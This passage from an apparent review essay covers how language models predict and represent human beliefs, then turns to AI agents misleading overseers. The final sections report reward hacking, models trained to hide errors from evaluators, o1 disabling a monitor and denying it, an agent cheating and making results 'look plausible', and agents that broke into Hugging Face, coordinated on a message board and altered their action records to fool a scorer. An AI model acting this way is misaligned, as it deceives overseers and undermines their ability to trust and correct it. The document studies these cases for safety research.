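A second task required the models to reason in the other direction, from choices to preferences. They saw pairs of choices, drawn from a set of 47, and judged which was stronger evidence that the chooser liked a particular sweet. For example, choosing it over two other sweets together is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. Jern and colleagues had given people the same choices in 2017 and found that people's judgements correlated at 0.98 with a model that assumes a rational chooser. GPT-4o's judgements correlated with people's at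 0.97.

People therefore make the same assumption about others, at least when they interpret choices. This may be why a language model's picture of human behaviour seems right to its users. But Liu and colleagues had no data on how well people predict others' gambles, so their study doesn't show that people would have predicted them better than the models did. They cite earlier research in which people expected others to be less swayed by risk than they were.

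### Newer models and their own mistakes

Later models also seem to expect too much of people in games of strategy. Economists at HSE University had several models play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100. In a common version, the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best choice is 33. If they all work that out, the best choice is 22, and repeating the reasoning indefinitely leads to 0. People usually stop after a step or two. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* reports that the models overestimated how logically both first-year students and experienced scientists would play, and often lost by playing "too smart". The models included Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality,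 study finds*.

Recent models often lack the biases that might help them predict people's errors by simulation. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that advanced models became more human-like on tasks about preferences but frequently gave the rational answer on tasks about beliefs. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the familiar errors on classic tests of bias. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the models' answers on average moved in the opposite direction from the human biases, except for anchoring, the pull of a number one has just seen. A model that predicted the farmer's answer by solving her problem itself would probably say 12.5%.

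### Predicting a student's wrong answer

Mathematics teachers often have to predict faulty reasoning, and they have catalogued many of its forms. Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, used a set of 1,857 school questions in which experts had matched many of the wrong options to specific misconceptions. In one of their examples, students have to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10. The right answer is 17 − (−10) = 27, but a student who believes the range is the largest number will answer 17.

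In one study, researchers told language models which misconception a student had and asked which of four options the student would choose. GPT-4.1 answered 92.4% of the questions correctly but predicted the student's wrong answer only 66.3% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 74.1% and 40.6%. Some of the wrong predictions may be due to ambiguous descriptions of the misconceptions. For example, "Does not subtract the smallest number from the largest" fits several wrong answers, so no predictor could tell from it which one the student would choose.

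Inferring the misconception from a student's wrong answer was harder still. Each model described the student's error, and the researchers ranked all 2,587 misconceptions in the collection by how closely they resembled that description. The model earned 1 point if the right misconception came first, half a point if it came second, a third of a point if third, and so on down to 25th place. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.271.

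Ross and Andreas also trained a small Llama model on errors it had generated. The model proposed a wrong answer, inferred a misconception that would explain it, and then simulated a student with that misconception. Examples counted for more in training if the simulated student gave the original wrong answer. This method required no examples of real mistakes and slightly raised the model's accuracy at predicting students' answers, from 40.8% to 44.4%.

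The answers in that study came from experts' ideas of what students get wrong. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) used 1.7 million responses from 5,000 real students. In one problem, students had to work out how many batches of a spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make if each batch takes ¾ of a cup. The answer is 12, but one student wrote 27, perhaps by multiplying 9 by 3 and forgetting the 4.

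Four open models did poorly at predicting whether students would answer correctly. The best was only about five percentage points more accurate than always predicting a correct answer. Llama 3.3 predicted success for 85.4% of the answers that were right and 87.4% of those that were wrong, so its forecasts were useless for identifying the students who would get a question wrong. The models did somewhat better at naming the most popular wrong option, with 47.9% against 35.8% for guessing, but fell well below chance at naming the least popular one.

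### A list of fallacies or a model of the reasoning

On well-known problems, a language model could predict people's errors almost as well from a memorised list of fallacies as from a model of their reasoning. Textbooks describe base-rate neglect, and a language model can learn from them that people overestimate the chance of disease after a positive test. That is enough to predict that the farmer will say far more than 12.5%.

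The prediction that people will overestimate fails if the disease is common. Suppose half the cows are sick and the test still flags 70% of sick cows and 10% of healthy ones. A cow that tests positive now has an 87.5% chance of being sick. A farmer who gives the share of sick cows that the test flags still says 70%, which is too low. A farmer who ignores how common the disease is says 87.5%, which happens to be right. Neither farmer overestimates, but a predictor who represents what each does with the figures forecasts both answers correctly.

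Students can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A student who thinks the range is the largest number will correctly answer 8 for the numbers 0, 3 and 8. A predictor who knows only that this student gets ranges wrong will wrongly expect a mistake. In *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), 1.6% of 20,964 real responses combined a right answer with a flawed explanation.

People seem to misapply their lists in this way. The spouses who expected self-serving ratings applied a generalisation that is often true to a case where it was false. Similarly, *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models trained to imitate a single misconception applied it to problems where it didn't belong. Adding correct solutions to the training material confined the error to the right kind of problem, in some cases when they made up as little as 25% of the material.

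A predictor could pass all these tests with a longer list that records each method together with the problems it affects. Tests that combine errors would be harder to pass this way. Suppose a student thinks that the range is the largest number and also overlooks minus signs, and she is asked for the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −20. The right answer is 37. The first error alone would give 17, and the second alone would give 20 − 2 = 18. With both, she will say 20. The list may well contain each error and the answer it leads to, but to get 20 the predictor has to work through the problem as she would.

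## What happens inside models that answer belief questions

Psychologists can only infer how people reach their answers from the answers themselves. With an openly available language model, researchers can also change part of the calculation and see what happens to the answer. They could use this to test whether a model handles a belief that came from a false report in the same way as one that is out of date because someone missed an event. So far they have mostly studied missed events and beliefs that the narrator simply states.

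A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called its activations. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of two small models processing false-belief stories. The probes could recover both what the protagonist believed and what was actually true. A probe can show that the activations contain this information, but not how the model arrived at it or whether the model uses it.

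### Lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the steps a model takes from reading a story to answering a question about a character's belief. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds. Some stories add sentences about who can observe whom. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer about what he believes her cup holds is "unknown".

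The researchers' main tool was a swap. They ran the model on two related stories, copied some activations from the second run into the first, and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly. For Llama-3-70B, the results fit the following steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind.
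2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup next to the mark for the second drink.
3. When a question asks what Carla believes the cup contains, it copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the end of the prompt.
4. These match the marks stored at "coffee", so the model retrieves "second drink".
5. It uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", and answers with it.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 4 and 5 lookbacks, because the model goes back to an earlier word for information it needs only now.

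One swap shows that these two steps are separate. In the first story the right answer was coffee, the second drink, and in the other story it was tea, the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the end of the prompt from the other story's run into the first story's run. When they copied from anywhere in layers 34 to 52, the answer changed from coffee to beer. Beer was the first drink in the first story, so the swap had carried over "first drink" rather than the word "tea". When they copied activations from after layer 56, the answer was tea in all 80 cases.

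A third lookback handles sentences about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues took a story in which one character couldn't observe the other and copied in activations from a version in which she could. Copying only the activations for the visibility sentence changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both. This suggests that the model creates a tag at the visibility sentence and uses it at later words to retrieve information about the observed character. The researchers couldn't establish exactly what the model retrieves.

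These stories contain no lies, and a lie wouldn't change the correct answers, because the instructions tell the model that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action. If Bob told Carla that the bottle held water, the model would still have to answer "unknown" for her belief. The main stories don't contain false beliefs either. Nobody changes what is in a container after filling it, so each character either has a correct belief or has none.

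Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar steps in BigToM, a test in which characters hold false beliefs because they missed an event. But the information was in different parts of the model's activations, so the model may not use exactly the same routine for different kinds of story. In stories with three characters, all three models in the study succeeded when no character could see another, but none was consistently right when some could.

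### A shared slot and two routers

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how a model keeps a belief separate from the facts. Its main items have two sources of belief.

| What the model reads | What it must complete | Where the belief comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Anna believes the cup is blue. | What Anna thinks | The narrator states it |
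| Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red. | What Anna thinks, or the true colour | The narrator states it |
| Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees only Anna. | What Carol thinks | Carol saw one event and missed another |

Carol's belief is false only if Ben paints last, and the researchers varied the order. When Anna is wrong, nothing in the story explains why. Someone could have lied to her, or she could have misread a label, but the model doesn't need that information to answer the question.

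The researchers trained a search procedure to find a small part of the activations that would change the answer when swapped between stories. They found one at the colour word and called it a value slot. Swapping its contents changes "blue" to another colour. A swap trained only on questions about Anna's belief worked almost as well on questions about the real colour, with 87% to 95% of its full effect in three models. The slot therefore holds a colour without marking whether it is the believed or the real one. A probe could still tell beliefs from facts at the same word, so the activations there contained that information, but the swap did not control it.

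The separation happens at the end of the question, through what the researchers call routing. A router is a part of the activations that determines whether the model reports the believed colour or the real one. The researchers tested this by copying the belief router from a story about a different object of a different colour, such as a green hat, into a question about the cup's real colour. The answer changed from red to blue, the colour Anna believed the cup was, and never to green. The copied part therefore carried the instruction to report a belief, but not the belief itself. The router for reality worked the same way in reverse, and each router had little effect on the other kind of question. When the researchers removed the belief router from one model, its accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to zero.

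A model needs to be fairly large to work out Carol's belief reliably without examples. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, partly because they tended to answer with the colour mentioned last, while three with about 7 billion succeeded. But with four worked examples, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 87% on the Carol items, whatever the order of events. The researchers studied the slot and routers in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

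The closest evidence on different sources of belief comes from comparing Anna, whose belief the narrator states, with Carol, whose belief the model has to work out from what she saw. In the base models, a swap trained on stated beliefs kept 74% to 97% of its effect on beliefs the model had to work out, and the reverse also held. But the two kinds of belief reached the slot differently. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer about 99% of the time, while adding a sentence about what Anna saw hardly ever affected her stated belief.

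A belief based on a lie might end up in the same slot in a third way, which would require the model to determine whether the hearer trusts the speaker. None of these items requires that.

In one check on GPT-4o-mini, the narrator said what colour a character, Anna, believed an object to be, and then somebody painted it another colour. When asked what Anna believed, the model gave the new colour 91% of the time if she saw this happen, and usually kept the old one if she didn't. If the narrator repeated the original belief after she had seen the repainting, the model always went back to it. A rule that relies on the latest statement of Anna's belief or event that would form one, whichever came last, would give all these answers. Anna also doesn't hear what the narrator says about her belief, so she has nothing to trust or doubt.

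In the companion paper *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that models also use similar routing for paintings, dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. They examined nine contexts, including reported speech, which their probes placed closer to belief than to the other kinds. That grouping is convenient when people say what they think, but a liar says one thing and believes another, and the hearer may believe either. A model that handles lies must represent the liar's statement, the liar's belief and the hearer's belief separately.

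### Filtering the story with SimToM

Other researchers have tried to help models by changing their input. In *Think Twice*, Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed SimToM, a method that draws on simulation theory and uses two prompts. The first asks the model which events in a story a character knows about. The second gives it only those events and asks the question.

Suppose Mia has lost track of her keys. SimToM handles two short stories about her quite differently.

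| Story | What the filter keeps | What the model must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Mia puts her keys in the drawer and leaves. Leo moves them to the shelf. | Mia puts her keys in the drawer and leaves. | Nothing difficult |
| While Mia is out, Leo puts her keys on the shelf. Later he tells her that they are in the drawer. | Later he tells her that they are in the drawer. | Whether Mia believes Leo |

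In the first story, deleting the event Mia missed leaves only one place where the keys could be. In the second, the filter correctly keeps the false sentence, because Mia heard it. But it would also keep that sentence if she had caught Leo lying every day that week, because it selects her evidence without determining how she weighs it. The filter could still help with the evidence about Leo. If he had lied to a neighbour and Mia never found out, the filter should remove that fact so it doesn't lead the model to predict that she distrusts him.

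SimToM worked well on the missed-event tests that Wilf and colleagues designed it for. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions that each of two models answered correctly. Each question had two options, so guessing would give 50%.

| Test and model | Direct answer | Step by step | SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, GPT-3.5 | 67.25 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| ToMi, GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.25 | 87.75 |
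| BigToM, GPT-3.5 | 41.0 | 56.25 | 70.5 |
| BigToM, GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.25 | 92.0 |

GPT-4 had little room to improve on BigToM, a test that its developers wrote using GPT-4. When people selected by hand what a character knew, models came close to solving both tests. That suggests this selection accounts for most of the difficulty in these tests, but it wouldn't in a test about lies.

### Weighing hypotheses

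AutoToM, by Zhang and colleagues, and a method called thought tracing consider several possible beliefs and judge how likely each one is. In AutoToM, a language model proposes what the character might have observed, believed and wanted, and estimates the probabilities that connect them. A program then combines these estimates using Bayes' rule. One estimate, as in the food-truck model, is the probability of a new belief given an old belief and an observation. If the observation is Leo's statement about the keys, this probability should depend on how much Mia trusts him. SimToM has no step for estimating this probability. AutoToM does, but it still relies on the language model to make the judgement about trust.

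Its way of choosing what to consider could also cause trouble with lies. AutoToM gives each possible explanation a score

$$U = -H - \alpha n$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty of its answer, $n$ is the number of mental states it considers, and $\alpha$ is the cost of each one. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and it already gives a 99% probability that Mia believes Leo. The uncertainty is then only 0.08 bits. Considering what Mia thinks Leo wants would cost more than it could save, even if that would show that she distrusts him. The score rewards confidence, and a confident answer can be wrong.

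*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced thought tracing, in which a language model writes hypotheses about a character's mind in ordinary sentences and gives more weight to those that fit the character's actions.

Someone's actions are evidence of whether they believed a lie. Suppose the keys must be in the drawer or on the shelf, and Mia goes to the place she thinks likelier 90% of the time. Leo tells her they are in the drawer, and she walks to the shelf. An observer who had thought it 90% likely that she would believe Leo should now put that at 50%, and one who had started at 60% should put it at 14%. Before she moves, the observer has only the starting estimate, so weighing hypotheses by actions helps more with explaining what Mia did than with predicting what she will do.

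AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o alone on MuMA-ToM is the better evidence here because that test includes deliberately false directions. But the questions are about the speaker's mind, so the result doesn't show that AutoToM can predict whether a listener will be deceived. Thought tracing did better than the reasoning models o3-mini and R1 on four theory-of-mind tests, although it sometimes proposed the wrong goals for a character.

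### A represented belief or a retrieval routine

The findings about models' internals support two readings. The model may represent what a character believes, or it may have a routine for finding the right word, with "belief" being only our label for the result.

The model can report the believed colour and the real one separately, and it works out Carol's belief from what she saw. Both are evidence that it represents her belief. Some behavioural evidence also supports this view. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, tested models in a game where they had to decide whether to give other players information, ask for it or do nothing. Recent models that had to choose without reasoning in writing did worse when characters' beliefs changed more often, but extra irrelevant events had little consistent effect. Ackerman interprets this as evidence that the models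 were tracking beliefs. But a retrieval routine might also slow down or fail with more changes, because it would have more entries to confuse.

Some evidence favours retrieval. The lookbacks resemble looking something up in a table under "Carla" and "cup". Beliefs and facts use the same slot, and similar routing handles what is in a painting. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, also found that wording matters. They tested 41 open models on stories in which a character either saw an object move or missed it. Only 14 were reliably sensitive to the difference, and the best model scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the sentence said what John "thinks" than when it said where he "looks". People showed the same bias, so the bias doesn't prove that the models lack a representation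 of belief.

A representation of belief should also affect what a model infers. In the companion paper, a swap in a 3-billion-parameter model could change the colour the model reported for an object without changing which person it assigned the object to under a rule based on colour. That story didn't involve anyone's belief, but a swap might similarly change a model's answer about what Carol believes without changing its prediction of what she will do. Researchers should check that the prediction changes too before concluding that a swap has changed the model's representation of Carol's belief.

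The two readings are compatible for simple stories. A stored link between Carla, the cup and coffee is close to what Butterfill and Apperly call a registration, and it may be all a model needs when a character misses an event. A story in which a character hears a false report would test whether the model has more than that.

### An experiment with a distrusted speaker

No known study of models' internals, including these, compares a belief formed from a lie with one that is out of date because the believer missed an event. The shared-slot paper mentions a "deception stimulus" in an appendix experiment on second-order beliefs in one model, but doesn't give its text. Ackerman's game lets players lie to opponents, but it treats whether an opponent would believe the lie as ambiguous and accepts any defensible action.

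A direct test could use Carol and the cup again. While she is out, Ben paints it red. He then tells her that he painted it blue, and she knows that he has only red and blue paint. Different versions of the story would vary what she knows about Ben.

| Ben's record | What Carol should think | Last-message rule | Reporting the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol has always found him truthful | Blue | Blue | Red |
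| Carol knows that he almost always lies about colours | Red | Blue | Red |
| He almost always lies about colours, but Carol has no idea | Blue | Blue | Red |

In a matching story without a report, Carol sees the blue cup before she leaves, and Ben repaints it while she is away. Researchers could train a slot swap on that story and test it on the first row of the table. If it worked, the model would be storing a believed lie in the same place as an outdated observation.

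They could then copy the activations for Ben's record from the second row into the first. If the model uses Carol's trust to work out her belief, its answer should change from blue to red. Copying the record from the third row should have no effect, because Carol doesn't know about it. The model could still be using a simple rule about known liars, so a further version would keep Ben's record fixed and vary how likely Carol thought he was to repaint the cup. If the slot swap works but changing Ben's record or Carol's expectations never affects the answer, the model is storing the lie as Carol's belief whether or not she has reason to accept it.

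## AI agents and the conclusions their overseers draw

An overseer is a person or program that judges an AI system's conduct from the available evidence. An overseer can form a false belief because of an untrue statement or a misleading trace. The would-be thieves in Teo's crumb game seemed to work out what someone else would conclude, but an AI system that misleads its overseer may not have done so, because training can produce untrue statements and misleading traces even in a system that has no model of the overseer.

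### The robot hand

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watched two clips of a robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A program called a reward predictor learned to score the robot's behaviour in a way that fitted these choices. In its basic form, it assumed that people prefer clip A to clip B with probability

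$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the clips' total scores. A clip that scores 2 points more than another should therefore win about 88% of the time. The robot's policy, which is the program that chooses its movements, then changed in whatever way raised the predicted score.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to its human judges to be grasping it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for the judges to estimate depth.

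OpenAI describes such policies as tricking the evaluators, but the robot didn't need to know that it had evaluators. A policy that starts with random movements will sometimes, by chance, line up the hand and the object as seen from the camera. If the evaluators prefer those clips, the reward predictor gives the movements higher scores and the policy makes more of them. The predictor models the evaluators only in the sense that it predicts their choices. It scores the robot's observations and movements, and does not represent what the evaluators think is happening.

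### An evaluator who sees part of what happened

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback to train language models. The person giving the feedback often can't see everything the model did, such as the web pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out the consequences in *When Your AIs Deceive You*.

They give the evaluator an evidence model. She sees a record $o$, such as a log file, and has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which events $s$ produced it. If $G(s)$ is what the events are really worth to her, the record looks to her as if it is worth

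$$G_{\text{obs}}(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The overseer tends to prefer records that look more valuable. Standard training treats her preferences as if she had seen the events themselves, so it favours the policy with the highest average apparent value, $J_{\text{obs}}$.

Lang and colleagues say that a policy $\pi$ shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, if

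$$\bar{E}^{+}(\pi)>\bar{E}^{+}(\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)>J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\bar{E}^{+}$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates what happened, counting underestimates as zero. In other words, compared with the reference policy, the policy looks better to her and she overestimates it more. The reference policy is normally the one that is actually best.

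In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second program. The table uses the paper's values, with a penalty of 1 point for hiding an error.

| What the agent does | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | Driver installed |
| Tries the second program and succeeds | 11 | Both installed |
| Tries, fails and leaves the error in the log | −4 | Driver installed, then an error |
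| Tries, fails and keeps the error out of the log | −5 | Driver installed |

Suppose the evaluator sees a log that mentions only the driver, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it hides a failure. She would estimate the log's value at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. If attempts to install the second program succeed half the time, the three possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | True average value | Average apparent value |
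|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| Try, and show any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try, and hide any error | 3.0 | 5.4 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors, although showing them is actually better. The evaluator overestimates the policy that hides errors by 2.4 points on average and doesn't overestimate the one that shows them, so this is deceptive inflation. Training would favour showing errors only if she put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, or about 83%. If hiding an error carried no penalty, any doubt in her mind would be enough for training to favour hiding. When Lang and colleagues trained agents in simulation, the agents switched between hiding errors and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

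The evaluator goes wrong because she doesn't know the agent's policy. If she knew that the agent always tries the second program and hides any error, she would reason like the sophisticated detective in the crumb game and take a log that mentions only the driver as proof of failure. She would then value the policy correctly, at 3.0.

Lang and colleagues also define an opposite fault, overjustification, in which an agent gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work went well and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They prove that if each sequence of events always produces the same record, and none of the truly best policies looks best to the evaluator, then any policy that does look best must show at least one of the two faults.

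In the example, the agent doesn't have to represent the evaluator's 20% suspicion, because her suspicion affects the rewards, which shape the policy. The definition of deceptive inflation concerns only the results of a policy, and Lang and colleagues note that other researchers also require intention. They suggest adding an evidence model to the training procedure so that it accounts for what the evaluator believes. This produced the best policy in three of four small tests where standard training had failed, though they attribute one of the successes to luck.

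### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect with real people as judges. In one task, a language model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers compared each model before and after training. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

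The reward for reading came from a model of human judgements. One version of this model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. Programs earned a reward if they passed two simple tests. Training barely improved correctness in any version, but the judges approved more answers and made more mistakes. The last column covers questions that the model answered incorrectly both before and after training.

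| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

In the first row, the judges did worse than they would have by guessing. They used their full time on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they hadn't become lazier. The flawed rewards seem to have been responsible. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models were correct more often and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

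After training, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers, and judges found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test a judge wrote. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the judges' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing simple tests, and the judges also wrote simple tests. No person judged the programs during training, so the model could become more misleading without learning anything about a particular judge.

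The researchers also looked for signs of intended deception inside the programming model, using a version of a probe that had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from another model deliberately trained to write them. On Wen's model, the probe did little better than chance. The model may not have been trying to deceive anyone, or the probe may have missed a kind of deception it wasn't designed for. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and judges with more time might have made fewer mistakes.

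### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a system anticipated its overseer's inference comes in three grades:

1. The system's conduct leaves the overseer with a false belief.
2. The system's conduct changes when only what the overseer can see or already believes changes.
3. The system's written reasoning or internal activations refer to what the overseer will conclude.

The robot hand and Wen's models reach only the first grade. After OpenAI changed what the robot's judges could see, the policy presumably improved because the judges rewarded different movements. To reach the second grade, a system would have to adjust to a change in what its judges could see before anyone rewarded it for doing so.

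Suppose an agent fails part of a task and has to report to a reviewer, whose approval it aims to get. Researchers could keep the task the same and vary only what the agent knows about the reviewer.

| What the agent knows about the reviewer | If it misreports by mistake | If it has a habit of claiming success | If it anticipates the reviewer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads only the report and trusts it | Errors at the usual rate | Claims success | Claims success |
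| She also reads the full log | Errors at the usual rate | Claims success | Has no reason to claim success |
| She reads only the report but disbelieves unsupported claims | Errors at the usual rate | Claims success | Has no reason to claim success |

The last row matters because an agent could have learned from past rewards to be honest when the reviewer can see the log. That rule doesn't cover a reviewer who sees only the report but doubts it.

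Written reasoning is more direct evidence, but a sentence a model writes about its overseer may have no effect on the model's actions. The same is true of internal signals found by a probe.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) describes earlier tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI systems. In some of these tests, OpenAI's model o1 disabled a monitoring mechanism and later falsely denied knowing anything about it. An evaluator who believed the denial would have a false belief. But the denial alone doesn't show that the model considered what the evaluator already knew, because a system that denied everything by habit would have said the same thing.

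METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, reviewed incidents of misaligned conduct in its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). According to a summary of the report, about 25 of the 44 incidents involved deceptive behaviour, and five involved actions that could fool users even if they looked more closely. On tasks that take eight hours or more, agents cheated in at least 16% of successful runs.

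The summary also describes a case from an Anthropic system card, the company's report on how it tested a model. An agent got a result by cheating, then widened the uncertainty range around it. In its reasoning, the agent mentioned human review and making the result "look plausible". The system card also gave interpretability evidence, which comes from examining a model's internals. The written reasoning is enough by itself to put this case in the third grade. The overseer was a person.

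In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which agents had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them shared ideas on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

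METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents found a way, within hours, to work out the flags without breaking into anything, but believed they couldn't use it. They had concluded from a paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of each agent's actions, find where the flag first appeared and reject any flag the agent hadn't obtained in the intended way.

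METR believes OpenAI hadn't included this check. The agents had drawn a false conclusion about their overseer, then reasoned at length about what that imagined overseer would infer. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record showed it had already seen its flag by improper means, and sometimes warned new agents not to look at theirs.

METR examined about 1,300 records. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and the estimate under a looser definition was about 50%. About 7% of the records contained successful alterations, all small. One agent considered what its overseer could still see after a deletion: "External scorer likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps."

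In every case METR saw, the agents' reasoning about altering records was about the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI also found little evidence that the models tried to get past human reviewers, and says they wrote very openly about trying to deceive the graders.

The two reports appear to conflict on whether the alterations worked. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate the record of an agent's actions, but that none affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. METR, however, found altered outputs in the records that OpenAI gave it. The reports may be describing different attempts or logs. METR also relied heavily on AI tools to search the records, and says it can't rule out subtler alterations that those tools missed.

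The incident also provides some evidence of the second grade. Agents whose records already looked incriminating were often very interested in changing the past record, while agents with clean records had a reason to avoid seeing the flag. The agents tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, which they seemed to think the scorer wouldn't read. Their conduct therefore matched what they seemed to believe the overseer could see. But the incident was not a controlled experiment, and agents with different records also differed in how long they had worked and which messages they had read.

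| Case | Did it mislead an overseer? | Did conduct change with the overseer's view? | Is there a sign of anticipation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Yes | Not tested without new rewards | None reported |
| Wen's models | Yes | Not tested | The probe did little better than chance |
| Agent in the Anthropic system card | It tried to | Unclear | Yes, in its reasoning |
| Agents in the Hugging Face incident | They tried to, with no general success | Suggestive evidence | Yes, in many agents' reasoning |

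The strongest evidence of anticipation comes from agents that never found a general way to fool the scorer. Systems that show no sign of anticipation produced the clearest misleading outcomes, so an overseer who watches only for signs of intent would miss what happened with Wen's models.

### Habit, imitation and error

A learned habit of cheating could explain part of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the training that contributed to the incident. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. An agent with this history may cheat without much reasoning about the overseer.

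Habit explains the warnings to newcomers less convincingly, because the warnings fitted the particular check that agents expected in this test. Earlier training might have included similar checks, though. METR suggests that training may also explain why the agents ignored their written reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or penalising it. METR's inquiry did not cover how the conduct arose in training, so the only evidence on this comes from OpenAI. METR had previously called for independent investigators to examine it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

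The agents may also have been imitating text. Language models train on many accounts of people covering their tracks, and a model can reproduce that kind of reasoning in a similar situation. The agents also read one another's messages. One of the first agents on the board told a newcomer that the scorer was strict about how agents had obtained their flags, and the newcomer went on to direct hundreds of others. Many agents that wrote about the scorer may have accepted what they last read, so they don't count as independent cases of an agent working out what an overseer would think. But an agent that imitates can still anticipate its overseer's conclusions, because it can borrow an idea about the overseer and then use it to choose its actions.

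When the only evidence is a misstated result, error is the most plausible alternative to deception. An agent may report that its work is finished because it misread its own output, just as Jessica might have sent Kevin to the wrong cabinet by mistake. Error is a poor explanation in the Anthropic case, because the agent's reasoning mentioned how the result would look to a reviewer.

Aoshima and Akiyama argue that safety tests need to separate learned sequences of behaviour from something inside the model that works like an intention. Retraining a model on one instance of deception may remove a habit, but an underlying intention would show up again in other situations. They tested open models from Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI with stories about beliefs, and the models did worse as the questions became harder. They concluded that none of these models showed a capacity for scheming.

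That conclusion is too strong if scheming includes any conduct that misleads an overseer, since the robot hand misled its judges without understanding any stories. Good scores would not settle the matter either, because a model that chooses to deceive in a story, as GPT-4 did in Hagendorff's stories, may not deceive its own overseer. Aoshima and Akiyama themselves warn that an ability to reason about characters may not carry over to interaction, where a model may lack facts about the other person that a story would supply.
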